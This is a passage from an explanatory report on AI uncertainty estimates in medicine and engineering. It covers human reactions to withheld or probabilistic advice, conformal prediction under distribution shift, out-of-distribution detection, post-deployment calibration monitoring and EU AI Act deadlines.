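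Jones and colleagues recommend reducing differences in the model's accuracy between groups before adding abstention. They used a training method called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which focuses on the group with the highest error instead of the average error. The resulting models had similar accuracy in all groups, and abstention then improved accuracy in every group. The method requires group labels during training, which developers often don't have.

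If developers know which group each case belongs to when the system is in use, they can also set a separate threshold for each group. Dong and Shinnou's upper limit could then apply within each group, although every group would need enough labelled cases. Equal error rates usually require more referrals from groups on which the model performs poorly, so a hospital has to decide whether unequal errors or unequal waiting does more harm. It can only decide this if the developer reports, for each group, the answer rate and the error rate among answered cases.

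Other remedies keep people involved in the most serious decisions. Under the Dutch strategy, AI alone would have decided 19% of the recalls, but RSNA reports that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Verboom suggests that radiologists could also review the exams that AI flags for recall, which would add only about 4.5 exams per 1,000 to their reading. AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammography Practical Applications* quotes a version from the study in which AI would act alone only on exams with a low probability of malignancy and high certainty.

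A referral rule based on uncertainty still misses the errors the system is certain about. A hospital can estimate how common these errors are by having people check a random sample of the released outputs. In the example of 10,000 cases, the system refers the hard ones and releases 9,000 outputs, 180 of which are wrong. Checking 500 released outputs at random would find about ten of these errors, which is too few to protect individual patients but enough to reveal a large rise in the error rate.

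## How people use uncertainty estimates

When an AI system refers a doubtful case to a person, the outcome depends on that person's decision. Researchers who estimate the benefit of referral usually assume that the person will decide as if no AI were involved. The Dutch mammography researchers, for example, counted the radiologists' original readings as the outcomes of the referrals. But experiments suggest that people may decide differently when they know that an AI has withheld its answer. Showing people the AI's uncertainty also changes their decisions, including in some cases where the AI was right.

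### Withheld predictions

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested the assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine real hospital cases of acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was contributing, and then chose treatments. They decided the first three cases without AI. For the other six, an AI model gave each condition a score from 0 to 100. One group saw every score, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of unreliable ones.

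The researchers picked the unreliable predictions by hand, knowing the correct diagnoses. They chose 28 predictions on which the model was right only about 10% of the time. No real uncertainty score could find errors so precisely, so the experiment measured how clinicians respond to almost ideal withholding. For the conditions with unreliable predictions, the results were:

| | No AI | Unreliable predictions shown | Unreliable predictions withheld |
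|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Missed diagnoses, when the condition was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses, when the condition was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Withholding the bad predictions restored most of the lost diagnostic accuracy, but clinicians made different errors than they did without AI. False diagnoses fell from 27% to 21%, while missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, a relative increase of 18%. The rise in missed diagnoses was not statistically significant, but clinicians also missed 35% more of the treatments that patients needed, and that increase was significant. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so fatigue may explain part of the difference.

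This change matters if a missed diagnosis does more harm than a false one. Suppose that 100 patients have a condition and 100 do not, and that each missed diagnosis counts as a loss of 100 and each false one as a loss of 10. At the rates in the table, the total loss is 4,170 without AI, 4,830 with the bad predictions shown and 4,810 with them withheld. Withholding them barely reduces the loss, even though it raises accuracy by eight percentage points. These rates are imprecise, but a hospital that looked only at accuracy would not notice how little the loss had fallen.

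Jabbour and colleagues suggest several explanations. Clinicians may have read a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. Everyone in that group had first answered a question confirming that a withheld prediction was not evidence for or against the condition, but they may not have applied this to every case. The scores that remained visible may also have made the other conditions come to mind more easily. If so, the effect could be weaker when a system withholds its output for a whole case, as in the mammography study. Clinicians also rated cases with withheld predictions as slightly harder (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI), which may have changed how they reasoned. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

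The harm from bad predictions appeared to depend on clinicians' professional training. Accuracy fell from 72% to 51% among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and from 65% to 59% among physicians, though the study was too small to test this difference. Jabbour and colleagues think formal training might reduce missed diagnoses by teaching users to keep considering conditions that a system leaves blank.

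### Uncertainty shown with the advice

A system can also show all its advice with the uncertainty beside it. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, tested this in a randomised trial with 30 US pharmacists. The pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference photograph, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI.

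For 15 of the pharmacists, the AI indicated only whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other 15 also saw a histogram of the probabilities for each possible drug, which came from 50 runs of a network with Monte Carlo dropout. The researchers included many more AI errors than the model normally makes, so that its advice was right for only 82 of the 100 bottles. The share of correct decisions was:

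| Situation | Bottles | No AI | AI without uncertainty | AI with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI advises rejecting | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI advises accepting | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI advises accepting | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI advises rejecting | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

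(Pharmacists working alone saw no advice, so their figures depend only on whether the drug was right.)

Lester and colleagues conclude that displaying uncertainty protected pharmacists from following AI advice to accept a wrong drug. But each pharmacist received this advice for only two bottles, so the rates of 83.3% and 76.7% represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. The evidence is stronger for wrong drugs that the AI correctly flagged, because each group made 330 decisions about them.

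Based on the percentages, the group with the histogram missed 18 of 360 wrong drugs, while the group without it missed 34. The histogram group also rejected 86 of 1,140 right drugs, compared with 52 in the other group. Most of the extra rejections came when the AI correctly advised accepting the bottle. The histogram seems to have reminded pharmacists that the AI could be wrong, making them more cautious even about good advice. It did make them less likely to follow false alarms, but they still rejected more right drugs after a false alarm than pharmacists working alone did.

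Lester and colleagues consider this a good trade, because an unnecessary double-check does less harm than giving a patient the wrong medicine. Whether they are right depends on how often bottles contain the wrong drug, which was 24% of the time in the experiment. Suppose the figure were 1.5%, the dispensing error rate the researchers cite for US community pharmacies, and the AI's advice were always right. At the rates in the table, adding the histogram would lead pharmacists to catch about six more wrong drugs in 10,000 bottles, but also to reject about 500 more right ones. That is roughly 80 unnecessary double-checks for each additional error caught, although pharmacists might react differently if errors were this rare.

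Pharmacists who saw the histogram also decided faster in all four situations, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds on average. But they were about seven years younger than the other group, and each group had only 15 people, so the difference in speed may have little to do with the display.

### Over-reliance and explanations

A person over-relies on an AI system if they give its advice more weight than its accuracy justifies. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang et al., 2025) measured over-reliance in 257 medical students in China. For each of 15 patients, a student divided 100 percentage points among five possible medicines, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and then revised the percentages. The model was right on 73% of the questions in the test bank, while the students had scored 62% on similar questions without help.

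Suppose a student gives medicine B a 30% chance, and the AI then recommends B. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other four medicines, Bayes' rule gives the correct new probability:

(0.30 × 0.73) / (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.27/4) = 0.82

A student who revises their estimate to 90% instead is treating the AI as if it were right about 84% of the time. In this way, the researchers calculated the AI accuracy implied by each student's revised percentages.

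Some students saw a single recommendation and others saw the AI's two most likely answers with probabilities, such as 70% for B and 30% for A. Half of each group also read an explanation. The table shows the average probability that students gave to the correct medicine after seeing the advice:

| Format of the advice | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 89.0% | 10.4% |
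| Probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| Single recommendation, with explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Probabilities, with explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% |

Without explanations, probabilities helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right, much as the histogram hurt when the AI approved the right drug. These effects cancelled out, and the overall averages were 67.7% with probabilities and 68.1% with a single recommendation. But over-reliance on wrong advice fell. Students who saw a single wrong recommendation treated the AI as if it were 80% accurate, while those who saw probabilities treated it as if it were 72% accurate, close to the true figure.

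Adding an explanation to the probabilities undid much of this protection. When the AI was wrong, the explanation raised the implied accuracy from 72% back to 80%. Language models write fluent reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones, and students seem to have taken the quality of the reasoning as evidence that the answer was correct. Even students whose first choice had been correct often abandoned it. After wrong advice, they gave the correct medicine an average probability of only 36%, or 21% if they had also read an explanation.

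When the advice was wrong, adding an explanation lowered students' accuracy by 6.6 points if they saw probabilities and by 3.1 points if they saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues write that probabilities therefore amplify the harm from explanations. However, among students who saw an explanation of wrong advice, those who saw probabilities were still more accurate than those who saw a single recommendation (11.6% compared with 7.3%). The single-recommendation group also started with such low accuracy that it had little room to fall.

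The researchers calculate that a system would be more helpful if it showed explanations only when its confidence was high. They did not test such a system on people, and it would still show persuasive explanations alongside wrong answers when its confidence was high.

### Numbers without a reference point

Confident errors are hard for users to notice because the display gives them no reason to doubt the output. Users also find it hard to interpret a confidence of 90% without knowing how often the system has been right when it reported 90%, or how it performs on similar cases.

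*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) discusses an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI system's performance. Telling people the system's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. They made better decisions when they saw how the system had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one, especially when the system was confident but wrong. To build such a display, developers would need enough labelled cases of each kind and a good way to decide which cases are similar.

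Participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the system better. Developers who choose a display by asking users whether it is clear may therefore choose the wrong one, so they also need to measure how good users' decisions are.

The format of an uncertainty estimate can also affect how people use it. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) randomly assigned people in a skin cancer screening task to one of four displays. One showed the model's raw confidence, such as 82%, and another showed a calibrated percentage, such as 72%. A third showed the calibrated confidence as a frequency, meaning the number of correct predictions out of a given number of cases. Calibrated percentages alone did not produce appropriate reliance, but people adjusted their reliance better when they saw frequencies. A frequency refers to a group of cases in which the system was sometimes wrong,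 which gives people a reference point.

Even a useful uncertainty estimate may not make people as accurate as the AI. *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 201 people recruited online named the plant or animal in each of 32 photographs. On their own, they were right 36% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 52% with a ranked list of labels from an AI model, or to 57% if the list also showed each label's probability with a coloured bar. But the AI's first label was correct for 59% of the photographs, so people in both groups would have done better on average by always choosing it.

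The shortfall came from the plants, which participants said they knew little about. When shown probabilities, they identified 53% of the plants correctly, compared with 58% for the AI's first label. For animals, which they knew better, they were right 63% of the time and the AI's first label 62%. Referring a case to someone who knows little about the subject can therefore make the result worse, even if the uncertainty is presented well.

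### Prediction sets and intervals

The lists in that experiment always had the same length. A conformal prediction set is longer when the model is less certain, so its length also gives the user information. In a randomised trial, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues gave some people conformal sets and others fixed-size sets with the same coverage (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024). People with the conformal sets were more accurate.

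Dongping Zhang and colleagues ran a large online experiment on labelling images, *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024). On easy images, people with prediction sets were no more accurate, and sometimes less accurate, than people who saw only the model's top answer or a fixed number of its top answers. The sets were most useful on images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small. The coverage guarantee does not extend to such images, so a developer can't rely on the sets to contain the right label for them.

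Doctors who monitor a tumour need a range for its volume. *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging* (Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at the University of California, San Francisco, that outlines meningiomas, the most common type of primary brain tumour. The system uses an ensemble of five evidential networks and produces, for each scan, a map of where the outline is doubtful and a 95% interval for the tumour's volume. If a later scan gives a volume well outside the earlier interval, the tumour has probably changed. If the intervals overlap, the difference may only be measurement error.

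The intervals could prevent doctors from mistaking a small fluctuation for growth, but only if they contain the true volume 95% of the time, as claimed. They contained it in 93% of 68 test scans from UCSF but only 73% of scans from 353 patients at Duke University, so doctors there who relied on the 95% figure would have been too confident. Guennoun and colleagues also separated data uncertainty from model uncertainty in their maps, but they consider a single interval more practical for clinical use.

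They did not test how the maps or intervals affect doctors' decisions. A separate UCSF trial, described in *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, is designed to measure the effect of intervals in other diagnoses. About 100 clinicians would assess eight simulated patients with chest pain or breathlessness, using AI predictions with and without 95% intervals. Half of the predictions would be deliberately misleading, to test whether intervals help clinicians recover from bad advice. The trial had not begun recruiting by May 2026.

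### Uncertainty that is not a probability

All these displays concern questions with a correct answer, but Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Quantification* that many uncertainties in medicine, teaching and law are not of this kind. They imagine a patient who visits often with vague, changing complaints that might indicate domestic abuse. Software can estimate the probability of various illnesses, but the doctor also has to decide whether to ask about abuse, when disclosure could put the patient at risk, and what to write in the medical record.

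Delacroix and colleagues accept that a diagnosis can often have a meaningful probability, such as a 70% chance of a bacterial infection. This uncertainty comes from a gap in knowledge that more information could fill. They contrast it with hermeneutic uncertainty, which exists when people can legitimately interpret the same situation in different ways. For example, more test results will not settle how to respond to a patient respectfully and safely, because the answer depends on values and on professional norms that change over time.

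They also worry that if software draws attention only to uncertainties it can measure, doctors may gradually lose the ability to notice the others. They would prefer a system that prompts the doctor to allow more time for the patient's account. Doctors, ethicists and patient advocates would decide together when such prompts appear and how to word them.

The definition of calibration supports part of this argument, because developers can check a stated confidence only on cases that have a correct answer. If experienced doctors disagree about what belongs in the record and none of them is mistaken, nobody can test whether an 80% confidence in one option is accurate. The number could at best be a prediction of how many doctors would choose that option, which differs from the probability that it is right.

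But a system still needs a number, or a rule that serves the same purpose, to route cases. Software that prompts doctors about possible abuse has to select some consultations out of thousands, because doctors would soon ignore the prompts if it flagged them all. Any narrower rule will miss some patients and flag others unnecessarily, and a hospital can only find out how many by counting. The proposal from Delacroix and colleagues also needs such a rule, since it has professional groups refine the conditions that trigger a prompt.

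The score can determine which patients get a closer look, but not what the doctor then does. Two doctors may agree that there is a 20% chance of abuse and still disagree about whether to record the suspicion. The score also depends on old records, which is a harder problem. If doctors often failed to notice or record abuse in some group of patients, those cases will count as "no abuse" in the training data, and the score will tend to be too low for similar patients.

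Delacroix and colleagues argue for their prompts but do not report a trial of them. The experiment on withheld predictions gives a reason to run one. In that experiment, a message meant to be neutral seems to have made clinicians miss more of the treatments their patients needed. A prompt about a patient's family life could also change which illnesses a doctor looks for.

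## Unfamiliar inputs and changed conditions

Developers fit and calibrate an uncertainty estimate on past cases, so it describes how often the model was wrong on cases like those and may not hold for new cases that differ. The tumour-volume intervals from UCSF, for example, were much less reliable on scans from Duke. A model also tends to make more errors on unfamiliar cases, so its uncertainty estimates can fail when they are most needed.

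### Three kinds of change

If x is an input and y the correct answer, the probability of meeting a particular case is:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

In a covariate shift, only the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes. Suppose again that one case in ten is hard, and that prediction sets contain the true answer for 95% of routine cases and 45% of hard ones, or 90% overall. If a hospital starts to receive four hard cases in ten, coverage falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.75, although the system performs as before on each kind of case.

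In a conditional shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input leads to different outcomes than before. For example, a new treatment may save patients whose test results used to mean a high risk of death. A model trained on older records will overestimate the risk for these patients, even though their records look like the older ones.

An input can also have a correct answer that is not on the model's list, as with the retinal diseases outside the classifier's nine categories. Recalibrating the nine probabilities doesn't help because all nine answers are wrong, so the only safe result is to abstain.

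*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison of uncertainty estimates under shift. The researchers distorted photographs in 16 ways, each at five strengths. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on ordinary photographs, but the calibration error rose considerably as the distortions became stronger. Ensembles performed best on the strongly distorted photographs, and five networks gave most of the benefit. When the researchers showed digit classifiers images that were not digits, most methods gave wrong answers with high confidence.

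### A benchmark on engineering data

Engineers often use a model beyond its training conditions, for instance to predict a power plant's output in a record heatwave. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 95% prediction intervals from 12 methods on seven public datasets. They compared three levels of shift:

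- Ordinary test data came from a random split, so the test cases resembled the training cases.
- Under soft shift, the test cases leaned towards one end of a variable such as temperature but still overlapped with the training cases. (The jet-engine dataset had no such variable, so its training data included a few engines with the new fault.)
- Under hard shift, the test cases came from conditions with little or no representation in the training data.

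On five datasets, the hard shift tested extrapolation to concrete older than 28 days, buildings with more glazing, a power plant in the hottest quarter of its hours, and yachts and naval vessels at higher speeds. The other two datasets had conditional shifts, in which the inputs looked familiar but their relation to the outcome changed. One used jet engines with a fault absent from the training engines. The other used a roadside air-quality sensor that researchers calibrated before December and then left running through the winter.

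The table gives average coverage across the seven datasets. Width is the average interval width as a share of the target's full range.

| Method | Ordinary data | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
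| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Boosted trees (NGBoost) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Boosted trees for quantiles | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Neural network for quantiles | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Split conformal, fixed width | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformal quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
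| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

Weighted conformal prediction can abstain, so its figures describe only the cases it answered. Under hard shift, it abstained on every case in three of the seven datasets.

On ordinary data, the four conformal methods had coverage of at least 0.946 on every dataset. Soft shift lowered average coverage modestly, but for ten of the 12 methods, coverage in the worst group was 0.05 to 0.10 below that average. On three datasets, the worst group was the cases furthest from the training data.

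Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always give an answer averaged between 0.40 and 0.75. The kind of shift mattered more than the method. These methods averaged 0.46 on the five extrapolation datasets and 0.81 on the two conditional shifts. Lawal and colleagues found no consistent difference in interval quality between the methods, although seven datasets could easily be too few to detect one.

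They also found that coverage can fall without any shift. The jet-engine data contain many measurements of each engine. When they put measurements from the same engine into both the training and calibration sets, coverage on new engines fell by up to 6 percentage points, and by up to 12 points in the worst group. The model's errors on the calibration set were too small because it had already trained on those engines. Hospitals with several scans per patient should therefore split their data by patient.

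### Why the intervals missed

If a decision tree's last split on glazing is at 20% of the wall area, otherwise identical buildings with 25% and 40% glazing get the same prediction and the same interval. In the building data, two tree-based methods predicted a heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre at 40% glazing, the same value they had learned at 25%, while the observed average was 25.4. Coverage for the tree-based methods on these buildings was 0.02 to 0.04. Conformal calibration could not correct this because it widened the intervals by an amount measured where the predictions had been accurate.

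Gaussian process intervals widen away from the training data, but the kernel determines how fast. With the default kernel, the intervals for the naval data contained every true value, but they were useless because they were about twice as wide as the target's full range. Tuning selected a different kernel, and coverage fell from 1.00 to 0.80. For the buildings data, tuning the kernel raised coverage from 0.08 to 0.48.

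The deep ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but they did not widen enough. A system could still use these widths to choose which cases to refer, even though the intervals contained the true value less often than the stated 95%. Labelled cases from the new conditions might be enough to correct the widths, but the researchers did not test this.

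Tuning didn't solve the problem because developers can only tune on the data they have. On ordinary data and under soft shift, larger gains during tuning tended to come with larger gains on the test cases (rank correlations of 0.33 and 0.40). Under hard shift, the correlation was only 0.04, and the tuned version beat the default in only 49% of comparisons.

### Weighted conformal prediction

For a covariate shift, developers can correct conformal prediction by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones:

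w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

If a kind of patient makes up 10% of the calibration cases and 40% of the new ones, each case of that kind has a weight of 4. For 90% coverage, the cut-off is the lowest score at which the calibration cases up to that score hold at least 90% of the total weight, which includes the weight of the new case.

With 99 calibration cases and one new case, all of weight 1, the total weight is 100 and the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, as in the unweighted method. If the new case has a weight of 11, the total is 110, and the calibration cases make up exactly 90% of it. If the new case has a higher weight, they make up less than 90%, so no finite cut-off is high enough and the interval becomes infinite. Lawal and colleagues count an infinite interval as an abstention.

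The coverage guarantee holds if the weights are exact, P(y | x) has not changed, and the old data include every kind of input that occurs in the new data. In practice, developers have to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. This requires a batch of new inputs, but not their correct answers.

The method worked well under soft shift. On six datasets, weighting raised average coverage from 0.91 to 0.95 and coverage in the worst group from 0.83 to 0.92. But the system abstained on 76% of the yacht cases, 54% of the buildings and 26% of the concrete samples. Unequal weights make a calibration set behave like a smaller one, with an effective sample size of:

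(Σ w)² / Σ w²

If 90 cases have a weight of 0.1 and ten have a weight of 5, the effective sample size is 59² / 250.9, or about 14. On the four datasets where the effective sample size was above 120, the system abstained on at most 1% of cases. The system abstained on 26% of cases with the estimated weights and 28% with the exact weights, so better estimates would not have reduced abstentions.

Under hard shift, the system abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% in the five extrapolation datasets. Abstaining was appropriate because the calibration cases contained no information about the new conditions. But the system still answered 3% of the concrete-strength cases, about eight per run, and its intervals contained the true strength in only 67% of those.

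On the two conditional shifts, the system answered 63% of the jet-engine cases and 32% of the air-quality cases, with coverage of 0.97 and 0.95. These good results are not guaranteed, because the weights depend only on inputs and cannot correct for a change in how inputs relate to outcomes.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A system can also screen inputs with a separate detector and refer the ones that look unfamiliar. Most detectors use either the distance between an input's features and those of the training data, such as the Mahalanobis distance, or the uncertainty of the model's output. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither quantity measures whether an input is of a new kind.

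In one experiment, a network was trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then shown dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The training task did not require features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the detector received similar features for both.

Output uncertainty has a similar weakness, because a model may confidently assign an unfamiliar input to a known category. The researchers tested 14 image models and found that uncertainty thresholds letting through 95% of familiar images also let through, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Some familiar images had high uncertainty because they showed several objects.

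Common remedies have limits. An ensemble's model uncertainty shrinks as developers add more familiar data, even though new kinds of input remain just as possible. Training a network to be uncertain about example outliers improved outlier detection on most tests but reduced accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images by more than 10%. An "other" category worked only for inputs similar to its training examples. A network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers labeled "other", correctly put bottles and cans in that category but not hamsters and mice.

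Li and colleagues call the whole approach fundamentally flawed. That seems too strong as practical advice, because the retinal system described earlier flagged most photographs of diseases outside its categories. But it missed some, and a detector that works on one kind of unfamiliar input may fail on another. A hospital can use a detector to catch some unfamiliar inputs, but it cannot assume that an unflagged input is familiar.

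### Combined safeguards in cancer pathology

TRUECAM, developed at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and described in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, works with existing models that classify cancers from digital images of tissue slides. According to PolyU (2026), it detects slides outside the model's scope, removes image regions too ambiguous to judge, and uses conformal prediction to keep the error rate within an acceptable range. Pathologists review the uncertain cases.

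The detector matters because a model that distinguishes two types of lung cancer cannot include a third disease in its prediction set. If the detector misses a slide showing a third disease, the conformal guarantee doesn't apply to that slide.

The researchers tested TRUECAM mainly on types of non-small cell lung cancer, but also on breast, brain and kidney cancers and a task with 46 classes. They used both specialised models and general-purpose foundation models. PolyU reports that models with TRUECAM were consistently more accurate, robust and fair than the same models without it. But its announcement doesn't give the size of the gains or the number of slides that pathologists would have to review, so readers can't tell from it whether the benefit justifies the extra work.

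An earlier study of prostate biopsies, *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, illustrates the trade-off between preventing errors and adding review work. The researchers trained a system on 7,788 biopsies from 1,192 men. In a test on 794 biopsies, the system made 14 errors in detecting cancer without conformal prediction and one with it. With conformal prediction, the system also flagged 175 predictions (22%) as unreliable. At most 14 of those could have been wrong, so pathologists would have reviewed at least 161 correct predictions to prevent 13 errors.

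### Online recalibration

If the correct answers become known later, a system can keep adjusting its intervals while in use. Gibbs and Candès introduced a simple way to do this in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, write the update as:

new allowance = old allowance + γ (α − err)

The target error rate is α, err is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of each step. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the error allowance by 0.009, which widens the next interval. A hit raises the allowance by 0.001, so nine hits cancel one miss, and the long-run error rate approaches 10% no matter how the data change.

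This can take a long time. If the allowance starts at 0.1, the average error rate over T cases can differ from 10% by up to about 91/T. That is 9 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 points after 10,000. (The system must give an infinite interval when the allowance falls below 0, and an empty one when it rises above 1.)

Late outcomes weaken the guarantee further. El Halabi and Brandt show that when each outcome arrives τ cases late, the rule behaves like τ separate sequences that take turns, each getting only a fraction of the updates. With a delay of 50 cases, the limit after 10,000 cases grows from 0.9 points to about 46, too large to be of much practical use. This is a worst case, and actual performance also depends on how long past errors remain informative. A delay of ten cases matters little if error patterns last for hundreds of cases, but a lot if they disappear after three.

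The guarantee also applies only to average coverage over time. Coverage of 93% for 11 months and 60% in the twelfth still averages about 90% over the year. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) notes that most online methods adapt slowly after a shift, partly because they keep using errors from outdated predictions. It proposes revising those past predictions as well.

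Online recalibration might help with the air-quality sensor. Before December, coverage on held-out data was at least 0.93. From December to March, the Gaussian process intervals covered only 0.69 to 0.74 of measurements each month. Data from before December showed no sign of this drop, but a few labelled measurements from December might have. Lawal and colleagues did not test how many would be needed.

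### Monitoring after deployment

How quickly a hospital can recalibrate a system or count its errors depends on when outcomes become known. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. The table compares validation, the first six months of use and the period after that:

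| System | Time until outcome is known | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of ward patients | 24–72 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis risk | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome after a scan | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

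AUROC measures how well the systems separated patients with the outcome from those without it. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme, with high risks too high and low ones too low. In the first two systems, the slope fell clearly in the first six months while AUROC hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would have noticed the problem late.

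A delay of eight weeks can affect many patients. The outpatient system made 96,000 predictions during the study, or roughly 4,000 to 5,300 a month. If it had suddenly become unreliable one day, it could have made another 7,000 to 10,000 predictions before all the outcomes for that day's patients were known.

Some warning signs, such as missing inputs, are available immediately. In all four systems, calibration was worse in periods when more of the model's inputs were missing. Changes in patient demographics had little association with calibration. Missing data may have caused part of the decline by giving the model less information, but Kopanitsa cautions that these are only associations.

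Software can also compare recent inputs or outputs with older ones and raise an alarm when their distribution changes. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a model that predicted deaths among 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. The monitor detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. One of these changes coincided with a drop of 0.26 in AUROC for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The monitor detected no shift for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but it detected one in April 2020 when the researchers examined 14 days at a time.

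An alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become less accurate. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on chest X-rays altered in 30 ways, such as by adding blur or noise. A monitor of the models' internal features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a monitor of their outputs did so in 52%. The researchers then changed the features in ways that left every output essentially the same. The feature monitor still raised an alarm all six times, while the output monitor never did.

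The average change in the models' output probabilities best predicted how much the Brier score worsened, but it predicted losses in AUROC less well than a simple average from other kinds of alteration. The X-rays were altered artificially and neither model met the study's standard for accuracy, so the exact rates may not apply in a hospital. But Badea and colleagues saw the same difference between the monitors with two better models.

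Misidentifying the type of shift can also lead to a fix that does harm. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites a study in which recalibration could make calibration worse if a change in the images was confused with a change in how common a disease was. A monitor that tracks only inputs and outputs cannot detect a purely conditional shift, in which only the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes, because the inputs look the same and the model responds to them as before.

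Detecting that kind of shift requires correct answers for recent cases, including some that the system handled alone. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI classified as normal. This second reading can reveal a missed cancer long before it causes symptoms, although the radiologist may miss it too.

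## What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties for high-risk systems on providers, the companies that develop them. Providers must measure a system's accuracy and make it possible for people to oversee it. The provisions on these duties do not mention an uncertainty estimate for each output, although some researchers argue that the Act calls for something similar.

### When the EU rules apply

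Most requirements for high-risk systems would originally have applied from August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, because technical standards and national supervision were not ready. There are now two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the uses that the Act lists, such as employment, education and access to essential services.
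- 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Systems on the market before these dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without the accuracy requirements applying. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

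The Commission can also limit some of the requirements for products such as medical devices if existing safety law gives at least the same protection.

### What the Act requires for single outputs

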